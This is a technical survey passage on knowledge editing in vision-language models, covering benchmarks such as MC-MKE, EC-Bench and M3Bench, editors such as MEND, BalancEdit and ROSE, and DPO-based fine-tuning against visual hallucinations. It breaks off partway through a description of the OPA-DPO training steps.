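MC-MKE, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, measures consistency, the share of edits after which the model's answers about the picture agree with its textual knowledge. If an edit makes the model identify the person in a picture as Mac Allister instead of Messi, the model should also answer that the person plays for Liverpool. The benchmark includes only facts that the models could already state correctly, so missing knowledge cannot explain the failures.

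These are the results for such changes of identity in InstructBLIP, in per cent:

| Method | Reliability | New photographs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last language layer | 98.48 | 96.41 | 9.09 |
| Fine-tuning the vision-side connection | 89.57 | 90.30 | 38.07 |
| MEND on the language backbone | 88.58 | 85.21 | 9.46 |
| MEND on the vision side | 32.39 | 23.43 | 18.37 |
| IKE | 68.26 | Not tested | 49.05 |

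Fine-tuning the last layer taught the model the new name for almost every photograph, but it gave the fact that goes with that name only one time in eleven. Changing the vision side made the model give that fact more often, but fine-tuning that side left only 0.34% of unrelated answers intact.

Consistency appears far higher when the edit changes a fact in words and the test asks about that fact with a picture. Both questions then have the same answer, so a model that gave it to every question would pass. Last-layer fine-tuning scored 90.43% on this test but came close to doing that, since it preserved only 3.95% of unrelated answers. Changing an identity is a better test because the trained answer ("Mac Allister") differs from the answer that shows understanding ("Liverpool").

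MEND's text edits look more genuine. On InstructBLIP, MEND made 66.49% of the requested changes, 55.90% of the answers to questions about pictures matched those changes, and 79.34% of unrelated answers stayed the same.

### Entity identity confusion

If a model gives the new name for a picture but still gives the old person's facts, it may still be identifying the picture as the old person. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026) support this idea in *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*. They edited models to identify an image of person A as person B, and the models then often answered with B's name when asked about A in text alone. For example, after an edit that changes a picture of Joe Biden into "Donald Trump", the model may answer "Trump" when asked for Biden's full name.

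Their benchmark, EC-Bench, contains 1,545 edits adapted from VLKEB. In one of them, a photograph of the actor Jack Webb has to become Joseph Cotten. Three probes then test different links in the model:

| Probe | What the tester asks after the edit | Answer that counts | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity identity confusion | "Who is the actor Jack Webb?", without a picture | "Joseph Cotten" | Low |
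| Old binding persistence | Which role the man in the picture is best known for: A, Joe Friday, or B, Holly Martins | A, Webb's role | Low |
| New binding generalisation | Where the person in the picture died | "Los Angeles", the answer for Cotten | High |

The second probe asks about the man's roles instead of his name. If the model still identifies him as Jack Webb but has learned to call him Joseph Cotten, a question about his roles might reveal the problem, but asking who is in the picture would not.

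After its last layer was fine-tuned, LLaVA-1.5 gave the requested name for the edit picture 99.4% of the time, but confusion rose from 26.1% to 99.1%. With MEND, it gave the requested name 99.0% of the time and confusion was 97.2%. Confusion also rose with SERAC (75.4%) and IKE (66.9%), which leave the model's weights unchanged. In MiniGPT-4, Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2, MEND produced confusion scores between 68.8% and 94.2%.

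The unedited LLaVA's score of 26.1% is effectively the zero point of the scale, because the score uses teacher forcing, which gives partial credit for completing a name, and some pairs share words, such as County Tipperary and County Waterford. It does not mean that LLaVA mistook a quarter of the people for someone else. The score of 99.1% after fine-tuning is too high to come mostly from partial credit, so that confusion is real.

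Wu and colleagues conclude that the edits add a false link between the two names and leave recognition largely as it was. If $i$ is the picture, $e$ the old person and $e^*$ the new one, the intended and actual routes to the answer would be

$$\text{intended: } i \to e^* \qquad\qquad \text{actual: } i \to e \to e^*$$

The edited model still recognises Jack Webb but links him to the name "Joseph Cotten". This explains why the new name appears for other photographs of Webb and for questions that mention him without a picture. The results for MEND support this most clearly. After its edits, LLaVA still chose the old person's attributes, such as their role, 92.1% of the time, compared with 92.2% before. Its score for facts about the new person fell from 40.4% to 38.8%.

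The diagnosis fits some methods less well. IKE, for example, lowered old binding persistence on LLaVA to 45.4% and raised new binding generalisation to 63.2%, so the model partly treated the picture as showing the new person. Because IKE changes no weights, its confusion presumably comes from the correction in the prompt.

The probes do not rule out a simpler explanation. "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" closely resembles the edit question, "Who is the actor featured in this image?", so an edit might have attached "Joseph Cotten" to any question of that form. A question about a third actor would help separate the two explanations, but the three probes do not include one. The simpler explanation is quite plausible for last-layer fine-tuning, which also changed about three quarters of answers about similar but unrelated pictures. It is less plausible for MEND, which preserved 86.8% of those answers.

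The old-binding probe always lists the old person's answer as option A, so a model that favours the first option will seem to retain the old identity. If an edit had fully replaced that identity, the model should choose B and score near zero, but no method scored below 45% on LLaVA.

These findings need not conflict with the work of Fu and colleagues on separate neurons for words and pictures, because the two kinds of edit have different aims. Fu and colleagues treat it as a failure when a correction made with a picture does not reach text-only questions. If a model has the wrong country of origin for Angora rabbits, the correction should apply with or without a picture. But if it has only misidentified one animal, its knowledge of the species it wrongly named should stay the same. Similarly, if a model calls a nadaswaram an oboe, a good edit would change the name it gives the photograph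 but not its answer to "What is an oboe?"

### Moving the edit closer to the picture

The diagnosis suggests editing an earlier layer. Wu and colleagues draw on work that describes recall in two stages: early layers combine scattered tokens into a representation of a person or thing, and later layers retrieve facts about it. An edit to a late layer comes after the model has identified the person as Jack Webb, so the easiest way to produce "Joseph Cotten" is to change what the model retrieves about Webb. An earlier edit has a better chance of changing whom the model recognises.

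They tested this by fine-tuning LLaVA at different layers. Confusion stayed fairly low in the first few layers, rose quickly in the middle of the backbone and approached 100% near the end. They also moved MEND to earlier layers and tried both methods on the projector. The results, in per cent, were:

| Method and place | Requested name | Confusion | Old binding | New binding | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
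| Unedited LLaVA-1.5 | 32.4 | 26.1 | 92.2 | 40.4 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 99.4 | 99.1 | 72.3 | 33.7 | 24.3 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 5 | 99.5 | 45.1 | 68.8 | 53.4 | 38.7 |
| Fine-tuning, projector | 99.9 | 26.1 | 51.2 | 54.6 | 18.8 |
| MEND, layers 29–31 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 38.8 | 86.8 |
| MEND, layers 15–17 | 98.6 | 59.7 | 92.6 | 43.9 | 97.2 |
| MEND, projector | 70.7 | 26.1 | 87.6 | 54.3 | 48.1 |

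Moving fine-tuning from the last layer to layer 5 cut confusion by more than half without making the edit less successful. It also improved the model's answers about the new person. On MiniGPT-4, a similar change lowered confusion from 69.7% to 42.3%, but the rate at which the model gave the requested name fell from 100% to 82.2%.

Fine-tuning the projector had a perfect result on confusion only because text-only questions bypass the projector, so the score had to stay at 26.1%. The gains on new binding are better evidence that the change affected recognition, but that score rose only from 40.4% to 54.6%. Fine-tuning the projector also changed more than 80% of answers about similar but unrelated pictures. On Qwen-VL, tuning the vision side changed 96% of such answers. An adjustment that makes the backbone identify one photograph of Webb as Cotten can evidently change how it interprets many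 other photographs too.

MEND at layers 15 to 17 preserved unrelated image answers best, at 97.2%. But the old binding had not weakened, and confusion was still 59.7%, up from 26.1% before editing. Wu and colleagues call these layers shallow, but they are in the middle of a 32-layer backbone, so editing earlier layers might work better. No setting in the table combines a reliable edit, low confusion and good image locality with a real change in whom the model recognises.

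### Does the edit follow the object or the background?

A model can also base a corrected answer on the wrong part of a picture. Wang and colleagues use the term evidence misgrounding for cases where the edit works on the original photograph, but the answer changes with irrelevant scenery. In their test, Waterbird-Edit, the model has to say whether a photographed bird is a land bird or a water bird, and either kind can appear in front of land or water.

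They selected 500 photographs that the model had classified wrongly and corrected them one after another. Then they tested each correction on another photograph of the same species. These are the shares of correct answers, in per cent:

| Editor | All | Water bird, water behind | Water bird, land behind | Land bird, water behind | Land bird, land behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.2 | 60.9 | 80.6 | 98.5 | 94.3 |
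| LiveEdit | 83.8 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 67.7 | 96.2 |
| VICE | 93.4 | 88.7 | 94.6 | 96.2 | 93.7 |

Fine-tuning averaged 85.2% accuracy but reached only 60.9% on its worst group, water birds in front of water, where guessing would give 50%. This is surprising because a model that judged only by the background should do best on that group. LiveEdit, which adjusts the model's internal vectors, had the most trouble with land birds in front of water, which is closer to what one would expect.

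The choice of photographs could explain the reversed pattern. If the unedited model tended to call any bird near water a water bird, many of its errors would be land birds near water. Five hundred corrections drawn from those errors could lead it to associate water with the answer "land". Wang and colleagues note that the four groups were unequal in size and that an editor could exploit the resulting correlation, but they do not test this explanation. Fine-tuning also seems to have made the model more likely to answer "land" in general, since it did better on land birds against both backgrounds.

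When the background was removed, leaving only the bird, LiveEdit's score rose from 83.8% to 92.4% and that of fine-tuning from 85.2% to 87.8%, so the background had been lowering both scores. VICE's score fell from 93.4% to 89.0%. VICE had the smallest gap between its average and its worst group, at 4.7 points, perhaps because its prompts contain a written summary of the relevant visual evidence. The test used 500 related edits with only two possible answers, which is closer to teaching a classification than to correcting a single fact. It shows that background can distort edited answers, but not how often this happens after one correction to a name.

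### From corrected words to generated pictures

Some newer models generate pictures as well as text, so researchers can test whether a model edited to say that apples are blue will also draw a blue apple. The benchmark *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* tests this with 2,971 edited subjects on three such models. The drawing prompts never mention the new fact, and another vision-language model judges whether the picture shows it.

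The best overall result in pictures was 18.5%, for the model BLIP3o-4B edited with PMET, a weight-rewriting editor related to MEMIT. The same edits succeeded 76.3% of the time in text. The paper's abstract compares the 18.5% with a text score of about 92%, but that score comes from a different model, OmniGen2, and covers only edits to relations such as a person's occupation. For those edits, the new fact appeared in 13.15% of OmniGen2's pictures.

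Asking the model to state the relevant fact before drawing helped, but unevenly. With PMET, the share of correct pictures rose from 9.7% to 28.3% on Ovis-U1, the largest gain. On BLIP3o-4B, it rose only from 18.5% to 19.3%. In all three models, a language model passes internal vectors to a separate image generator. An edit can change those vectors enough to alter the next word without changing the picture. Ovis-U1 also has a fixed projection between the two parts, which seems to filter out much of the edit's effect. When Ovis-U1 first wrote the fact down, the change in the vectors reaching its image generator was more than eight times as large as without this step.

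Some failures may stem more from difficulty drawing than from a lack of knowledge. Changes of size and occupation were among the easiest to show, while unusual shapes were hard to draw, and a picture rarely reveals who created something. But success in text also fell by roughly 70%, before the model had drawn anything, when the prompt moved from a single object to the same object in an everyday scene.

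## What else changes, after one correction and after many?

After a single correction, a vision-language model can rely far more on the wording of a question than on the picture. Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing*, call this transient blindness. In their example, an edit changes a model's answer about the colour of a boy's shoes from "green" to "black". The model then also answers "black" when the photograph shows yellow shoes and when there is no photograph. Their results don't show the effect wearing off. It seems to be transient only in that it appears when a question resembles the edit.

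### Answering without looking

Standard locality tests miss this fault because they take both the question and the picture from somewhere unrelated. Han and colleagues mix the two. They pair the edit question, or a similar question from the same dataset, with pictures that do not belong to the edit, and count how often the model gives some answer other than the edited one, $a^*$:

$$\text{Score} = \mathbb{E}\;\mathbf{1}[f_{\theta'}(v, q) \neq a^*]$$

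The table shows results, in per cent, for single edits to MiniGPT-4 on the question-answering half of MMEdit. The last column shows the results after adding the remedy described below.

| Test | Question | Picture | MEND | MEND with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random image | Edit question | Unrelated | 3.0 | 62.0 |
| No image | Edit question | None | 8.5 | 76.0 |
| No image | Similar question | None | 23.0 | 88.0 |
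| Consistent image | Edit question | The similar question's picture | 1.0 | 52.0 |
| Consistent image | Similar question | Edit picture | 2.5 | 64.5 |
| Consistent image | Similar question | Its own picture | 82.8 | 81.4 |

MEND's reliability here was 99.7%, and it preserved 88.7% of answers in the usual image-locality test. Yet the edited model repeated its correction for 97% of unrelated pictures. LiveEdit scored 100% on image locality in the tests by Wang and colleagues. But when Han and colleagues ran it on BLIP-2, the edited model repeated its correction for every unrelated picture.

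The score is crude because any answer except the edited one passes, including nonsense. It also penalizes the edited answer when that answer is correct. For example, if the similar question is "What color are the shoes of this boy?" and the picture is the edited one, the model should say "black", but the test counts that as a failure. The results on VLKEB also complicate the diagnosis. When asked the edit question, MiniGPT-4 edited with MEND never gave the edited answer without a picture, but gave it with about 95% of unrelated pictures.

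Han and colleagues trace the problem to the last three layers of the backbone, which are the ones MEND changes. They worked backwards from the output to find the tokens that influenced it most. The edit did not change the balance between image and text tokens up to about layer 20, but the share contributed by image tokens fell sharply in the edited layers. For BLIP-2 on the consistent-image test, the edit shifted the model's output distributions at image tokens by only 0.025 times as much as at text tokens.

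Their remedy adds a third loss to MEND's training, which already has one for making the correction, $L_e$, and one for preserving unrelated answers, $L_{loc}$. The new loss, $L^M_{loc}$, penalises any change in the output probabilities on three of the mixed inputs: the edit question with an unrelated picture, the edit question with no picture, and the similar question with its own picture.

$$L = 0.1\,L_e + L_{loc} + L^M_{loc}$$

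The editor also generalised beyond the three cases it was trained on, with scores rising on other combinations such as the similar question without a picture. Reliability on MiniGPT-4 barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.4%. But on BLIP-2 the usual image locality fell from 95.6% to 80.5%, so some of the improvement came with more changes to unrelated answers. Even with the remedy, MiniGPT-4 repeated the correction for 38% of unrelated pictures.

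### Two hundred medical corrections

A hospital would probably correct a model many times and ask it the same routine question about many patients. Zhu and colleagues built their benchmark, M3Bench, around this situation. It has 16,276 questions about 1,398 images from four existing medical datasets. Half the images are X-rays, and most of the rest are CT and MRI scans. A language model labelled the images by finding, body part and type of scan, so the team could vary one of these at a time.

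The scoring is stricter than in most work on editing. The models generate their answers without teacher forcing. Locality is the share of previously correct answers that stay correct, so preserving a mistake doesn't count toward it. Generality is the share of previously wrong answers that become correct, which excludes answers the model already got right.

The four editors are MEND, GRACE, BalancEdit and LoRA. LoRA here means fine-tuning on one correction at a time, for five passes, in all the backbone's MLPs. The table shows results in per cent for LLaVA-Med, a medical version of LLaVA. The first number in each cell is for single edits, each starting from the original model, and the second is for 200 edits in a row.

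| Task | MEND | GRACE | BalancEdit | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 26 → 11 | 57 → 33 | 100 → 60 | 100 → 96 |
| Same question, unrelated image (locality) | 39 → 18 | 47 → 28 | 59 → 42 | 40 → 46 |
| Same question, same finding in another image (generality) | 29 → 12 | 68 → 43 | 82 → 63 | 98 → 95 |
| Other questions about the image (locality) | 52 → 14 | 47 → 33 | 88 → 71 | 65 → 3 |
| Reworded question (generality) | 33 → 27 | 47 → 39 | 71 → 59 | 73 → 71 |
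| Other type of scan (locality) | 69 → 61 | 93 → 71 | 98 → 70 | 95 → 54 |
| Other type of scan (generality) | 5 → 4 | 1 → 6 | 5 → 37 | 22 → 55 |
| Other findings in the same image (locality) | 7 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 29 → 47 | 29 → 35 |
| Edited finding alongside others (generality) | 17 → 4 | 9 → 6 | 31 → 23 | 63 → 68 |
| Follow-up scan of the same patient | 53 → 48 | 66 → 55 | 55 → 45 | 42 → 58 |
| Overall (harmonic mean) | 17 → 7 | 7 → 7 | 28 → 46 | 49 → 21 |

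After 200 edits, LoRA had kept almost all its corrections but lost 97% of its correct answers to other questions. BalancEdit kept fewer corrections but lost far fewer correct answers. The paper's appendix describes the other questions somewhat differently, as questions about the same disease, possibly with other images. Under either description, a doctor would expect the edits to leave these answers unchanged.

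LoRA's collapse is a result of accumulation, since a single edit left 65% of those answers correct. On Huatuo-7B, another medical model, Zhu and colleagues also measured the stages in between:

| Edits | LoRA, reliability | LoRA, other questions | BalancEdit, reliability | BalancEdit, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 81 | 100 | 76 |
| 50 | 86 | 68 | 76 | 67 |
| 100 | 68 | 46 | 69 | 60 |
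| 200 | 57 | 7 | 67 | 55 |

LoRA preserved 68% of correct answers to other questions after 50 edits, but only 7% after 200. A test that stopped at 50 edits would have made it look like the better choice.

The overall scores follow a similar pattern. LoRA had the highest overall score on all four medical models after single edits, and BalancEdit did after 200 edits. But the overall score is a harmonic mean, so one very low score pulls it down sharply. Without the task on other questions, LoRA's overall score on LLaVA-Med after 200 edits would be about 58% and BalancEdit's about 45%. The ranking therefore depends on this penalty, which seems fair because a model that gets nearly every other question wrong is of no use in a clinic.

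In Zhu and colleagues' tests, MEND corrected a surprisingly low 26% of errors in LLaVA-Med with single edits, whereas Nikandrou and colleagues got 93.1% with it on Qwen3-VL. The setup may be at fault, because Zhu and colleagues trained MEND in one pass at a learning rate of 0.05, which is very high for an editor of this kind.

Some generality scores rose as edits accumulated. LoRA fixed 22% of errors on other types of scan after one edit and 55% after 200. By then the model had probably learned from the corrections, as it would from a small training set, how questions in these datasets are usually answered.

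No editor did well on follow-up scans, where the model is edited on one image and tested on a later image of the same patient. In one case, BalancEdit corrected Huatuo-34B's reading of a chest scan that showed consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). Three months later, the patient's scan was healthy. The unedited model read this later scan correctly, but the edited model reported consolidation. The two scans look very similar because they show the same chest, but the edit should apply only to the earlier one.

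### A narrow cone

Zhu and colleagues explain these failures by the geometry of the models' internal vectors. As well as the average cosine similarity of about 0.8, they calculated the length of the average vector, after scaling every vector $x_i$ to length 1:

$$R = \left\| \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i \right\|$$

$R$ ranges from 0, when the vectors point evenly in all directions, to 1, when they all point the same way. The measured value was about 0.9. This is the same finding in another form, because with many vectors $R^2$ is almost exactly the average cosine, and $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The vectors lie in a narrow cone, and those for brain and abdominal scans are close together.

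A weight change made for one input also affects other inputs in proportion to their similarity, as in the worked update for MultEdit, so it should spill over widely when their vectors lie in a narrow cone. To look for this, Zhu and colleagues edited Huatuo-7B only on questions about the brain and lungs, then compared the average vectors for the brain, lungs, heart and abdomen before and after. LoRA moved all four averages, while BalancEdit moved almost only those for the brain and lungs.

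The cone may explain why each edit spills over, but it was there before the first edit, when LoRA still preserved most answers. It also poorly explains the results for general-purpose models. Medical training narrows the cone (on one dataset, $R$ rose from 0.825 in LLaVA to 0.888 in LLaVA-Med), so general models should be easier to edit. On other questions about the image, LoRA preserved 28% and 39% of answers in the general models after 200 edits, compared with 3% to 11% in the medical models. But on other types of scan, it preserved only 14% in Janus-Pro-7B, a general model, compared with 49% to 57% in the medical models.

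According to the same account, BalancEdit has the opposite weakness, because it applies each stored edit either in full or not at all. This is a problem when patients have several conditions at once, as they often do. In one example, BalancEdit taught Huatuo-34B to identify a single brain lesion, but the correction failed on an image of the same patient with a second lesion.

Zhu and colleagues made edits using chest images with only one of four findings, such as pneumothorax (air around the lung), then compared these images with ones showing several findings. Before editing, the vectors for the two groups overlapped heavily. LoRA brought their averages closer together, while BalancEdit pushed them apart. That fits BalancEdit's low score for findings that appear alongside others, which was 23% on LLaVA-Med against 68% for LoRA. However, brain edema accounts for 660 of the 1,000 edits in that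 test.

### The radius is hard to set

The radius depends on a weight, $\alpha$, and a larger $\alpha$ makes BalancEdit apply its edits more widely. At $\alpha = 0.02$, 11% of unrelated images triggered a stored edit with LLaVA-Med, compared with 72% with BioMed-Qwen. Corrections transferred best to other images at $\alpha = 0.2$ in LLaVA-Med and $\alpha = 0.08$ in BioMed-Qwen. Zhu and colleagues chose $\alpha$ for each model from eight candidates based on scores on M3Bench itself, which somewhat inflates BalancEdit's results.

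The radius also determines how many separate corrections the editor stores, since an edit that falls within an old radius goes on training the old matrix. For 200 edits to Huatuo-7B, the results were:

| $\alpha$ | Separate matrices | Reliability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 131 | 93.0 |
| 0.02 | 70 | 70.5 |
| 0.05 | 11 | 68.5 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 49.5 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 46.5 |

Every test question triggered an edit at every setting, so widening the radius only made more corrections share a matrix. Roughly half the pairs of edits that shared a matrix changed its weights in opposing directions. The main experiments used a setting of 0.05 for this model, so 200 corrections shared 11 matrices. Much of BalancEdit's loss of reliability may therefore come from this choice of setting, which favoured the other tasks.

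These tests also weaken the geometric explanation. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the value used for LLaVA-Med in the main results, 97% of unrelated images and all the other questions about an image triggered a stored edit. The gate was open nearly all the time, so it cannot explain why 71% of the answers to those other questions stayed correct. A more likely reason is that BalancEdit changes one matrix in the last layer, while LoRA changes MLPs throughout the backbone.

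Zhu and colleagues compared places to edit in Huatuo-7B using BELoRA, a hybrid that switches LoRA matrices on and off with BalancEdit's gate. Editing the projector and the late layers of the backbone gave the best overall score, 49%. Adding the vision encoder gave 48%, and the worst combinations scored 42%. Editing the projector and every layer of the backbone raised reliability from 64% to 95%, but reduced the share of errors fixed on images with several findings from 47% to 16%. On follow-up scans, BELoRA scored between 25% and 32% regardless of which parts were edited, about half the score of either BalancEdit or LoRA.

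### Early corrections fade

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MINED*, tested what happens to earlier corrections when the edits concern facts that change over time, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive. They collected 1,504 questions that LLaVA-1.5 had got wrong, then compared restoring the original weights after every edit with making all the edits before testing any of them. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the requested answer.

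Three of the nine tasks say little about forgetting. Two ask about dates for which no answer exists, and the right response is always "Unknown". The third requires only a yes or a no. Later edits on such tasks often repeat the answer of earlier ones, and last-layer fine-tuning scored 99% or 100% on all three even after the full series. The other six tasks give a clearer picture:

| Method | All nine tasks, single → series (%) | Six tasks with varied answers, single → series (%) |
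|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last language layer | 97.2 → 54.0 | 95.7 → 31.1 |
| Fine-tuning the projector | 86.6 → 34.8 | 87.3 → 10.1 |
| SERAC | 61.6 → 51.2 | 65.9 → 47.9 |

SERAC corrected the fewest errors at first but retained the most corrections, because it stores each request separately. It can still retrieve the wrong one. On questions that give the date indirectly, such as which club a player was at "when Jeff Bezos served as CEO of Amazon", its score fell from 66.5% to 5.9%. Those questions differ only in small details, which probably causes its classifier to select the wrong request.

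Jiang and colleagues also followed individual corrections. They fine-tuned the last layer of LLaVA-1.5 on one correction, then on 10, 20 or 50 others, and returned to the first:

| Later edits | 0 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current facts, such as a player's club | 100 | 83.4 | 76.4 | 70.0 |
| Which of two events came first | 100 | 60.0 | 54.6 | 43.1 |
| Average of six tasks | 100 | 68.9 | 63.5 | 56.8 |

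Most of the loss came within the first ten edits. The suggested cause is that fine-tuning fits each new example as closely as possible without preserving the fit to earlier ones. This experiment tested only fine-tuning, so it does not show whether corrections made with MEND or BalancEdit are lost at the same rate.

### Editors for long series

Lifelong editors try to protect earlier corrections while adding new ones. ROSE, by Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, makes its changes in a copy of one MLP matrix, at layer 26 of LLaVA-1.5, and leaves the original in place. If $x$ is the input vector from an earlier edit, a new weight change $\Delta W$ leaves that edit's output alone when

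$$\Delta W x = 0$$

ROSE therefore keeps a set of perpendicular directions, $Q$, that spans the earlier inputs, and removes from each new gradient $G$ the part that would affect them:

$$G \leftarrow (G - GQQ^\top) \odot M$$

The mask $M$ limits the update to the half of the copy's weights that have changed most from their original values, which is meant to preserve the rest of the model's knowledge.

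Suppose, in two dimensions, that the first edit used the input (1, 0) and the second needs to change the output for (0.8, 0.6). ROSE's projection keeps only the part of the second input at right angles to the first, which is (0, 0.6). This leaves the first correction intact, but the update has to be larger to have the same effect. The output for (0, 1) therefore moves by 1.67 times the intended correction, compared with 0.6 times under an ordinary update. This factor grows as the inputs become more alike, which is a concern if they lie in a narrow cone.

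The protection is also approximate. ROSE summarises each earlier input by its average visual token and its last text token, and applying the mask after the projection can bring back some of the interference that the projection removed.

A gate then controls when ROSE uses the copy. It compares the average visual and text vectors of a new input with those of every stored edit. Even when the gate is open, ROSE changes only the output values where the copy and the original differ by an unusually large amount.

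Song and colleagues report these results, in per cent, for LLaVA-1.5 on VLKEB. They took the other methods' figures from the paper that introduced LiveEdit. RECIPE retrieves a learned prompt for each edit, while LEMoE and LiveEdit distribute edits among small added modules.

| Method | Reliability after 1 edit | After 100 | After 1,000 | New images, after 1,000 | Image locality, after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
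| Fine-tuning the language backbone | 94.29 | 75.41 | 68.14 | 66.98 | 75.35 |
| MEND | 92.13 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| SERAC | 89.77 | 72.25 | 60.93 | 60.06 | 15.04 |
| LEMoE | 94.85 | 83.07 | 67.97 | 58.16 | 44.06 |
| RECIPE | 92.67 | 73.97 | 62.00 | 61.50 | 82.07 |
| LiveEdit | 96.43 | 94.56 | 92.22 | 82.75 | 100.00 |
| ROSE | 100.00 | 98.22 | 95.24 | 84.53 | 88.39 |

MEND had stopped working within 100 edits, presumably because it learned to edit the original weights and each edit takes the model further from them. ROSE and LiveEdit both held up well, and neither was clearly better on these numbers. ROSE kept slightly more corrections here, while LiveEdit left unrelated image answers unchanged. On the question-answering half of MMEdit, LiveEdit's corrections carried over better to new wordings (90.16% against 80.85%) and new images (84.30% against 77.81%). On MiniGPT-4, LiveEdit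 was also more reliable on VLKEB (93.41% against 91.12%).

Removing ROSE's projection lowered reliability after 1,000 edits from 95.24% to 78.71%. Removing the gate lowered image locality from 88.39% to 25.97%. Removing the mask lowered reliability to 90.07% but had almost no effect on image locality (88.14%), even though the mask is meant to protect existing knowledge.

ROSE needs little time or memory. Each edit took 1.3 to 1.7 seconds on one consumer graphics card, and 1,000 edits added about 224 megabytes of memory. But each edit can use up two protected directions, one visual and one textual. In LLaVA-1.5 the matrix takes inputs with 11,008 dimensions, so about 5,500 sufficiently different edits would leave no free direction for another. Song and colleagues suggest compressing the stored directions at that point, which would somewhat degrade old edits, but they tested only up to 1,000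 edits and did not try compression.

They also don't test inferences from the corrected facts, general ability, or transient blindness. ROSE could well be prone to transient blindness, because its gate opens when either the picture or the text closely matches a stored edit and the other passes a much lower threshold. Asking the edit question about a different picture might meet that condition. LiveEdit's perfect image locality in the table is not reassuring, because LiveEdit did poorly when Han and colleagues changed the picture and kept the question.

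### Fine-tuning after an edit

Developers often continue training a model after editing it, and this can undo the correction. The direct evidence comes from text-only models. When Guo, Syed and colleagues retrained edited models on half of the original facts, much of the old information came back unless the edits had targeted the layers that retrieve facts. This is a severe test, and ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated material might undo less of the correction. For vision-language models, the nearest evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who measured how corrections faded as the model was trained on other corrections.

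Corrections stored outside the weights should survive later fine-tuning, but only with some editors. SERAC's list and classifier do not depend on the model's internal vectors, so they would still work. GRACE, BalancEdit and ROSE recognise an edited input by comparing the model's internal vectors with stored ones. Fine-tuning can shift the model's vectors, as the narrower cone in LLaVA-Med shows, and a stored correction might then fail to apply, or apply to the wrong inputs. Anyone who fine-tunes an edited model would have to retest the old corrections and probably remake some.

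## How does preference fine-tuning correct the same models, and at what cost?

Preference fine-tuning can reduce faults that no single edit request specifies, such as a tendency to mention a fork in every picture of a meal. On LLaVA-1.5, the best methods based on direct preference optimisation (DPO) have cut the share of image descriptions that contain a hallucination by two thirds or more, but the trained models often mention or recognise fewer of the objects actually in the picture.

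### One pair about a missing fork

Suppose a photograph $m$ shows a plate of pasta on a table with no fork. A preference pair could then consist of:

- the question $x$: "What is the fork made of?"
- the preferred answer $y_w$: "There is no fork in the picture."
- the rejected answer $y_l$: "The fork is made of steel."

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, trained models on pairs like this one because questions that take an absent object for granted are especially misleading. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly confirmed 94.85% of the objects in a picture. It was right 58.50% of the time when asked directly about a plausible but absent object, but pointed out the mistake only 5.85% of the time when the question presupposed the object.

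DPO keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training and compares the model with it. For one pair, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, m)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x, m)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, m)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x, m)}\right]\right)$$

$\pi_\theta(y \mid x, m)$ is the probability the model being trained assigns to the whole answer $y$, and $\pi_{ref}(y \mid x, m)$ is the probability the frozen copy assigns to it. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy, and a smaller value lets it move further away. The whole expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin.

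Each logarithm in the brackets is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. With $\beta = 0.1$, two quite different outcomes have the same loss:

| | Change for the preferred answer | Change for the rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| First outcome | +1 | −4 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Second outcome | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.474 |

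In the first outcome, "There is no fork in the picture" has become 2.7 times as likely as before. In the second, it has fallen to 37% of its original probability. The loss is the same in both because it constrains only how much one answer's probability changes relative to the other's. In the second outcome, both answers have lost probability to answers outside the pair, some of which may also be wrong.

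This happens in practice. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, found, like several earlier teams, that the preferred answer can become less likely during training. They therefore add a term that depends on the preferred answer alone:

$$L_{anchor} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, m)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x, m)}\right)$$

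This term is 0.644 for the first outcome and 0.744 for the second, so training now favours the first.

Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer would also raise that answer's probability, but it would not show the model the steel fork as an answer to avoid.

### Who wrote the answers?

A developer could ask a person or a stronger model to write the preferred answers. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO learns poorly from such answers if the model would almost never write them. They call an answer on-policy if the frozen copy gives it a probability above some small threshold, and off-policy otherwise.

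The difficulty arises because a pair's influence on training, which is proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$, shrinks as the margin grows. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training raises a short preferred answer's log-probability from −60 to −40, while the rejected answer's stays the same. The margin is now 2, and $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. But the preferred answer's probability is still only about four in a billion billion, so the model will practically never write it.

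In the formal version of the argument, the starting probability is zero, so DPO could never teach the answer. Real language models give every answer some probability, so it is more accurate to say that DPO would teach it very slowly.

OPA-DPO, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, first makes the corrected answers more familiar to the model:

1. LLaVA-1.5 answers 4,800 questions and prompts about images.
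2. GPT-4V, a stronger model, checks each answer sentence by sentence and changes as little as possible to correct it.
3. Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA trains LLaVA on the corrected answers and on reference answers from the dataset. This makes both kinds more probable.
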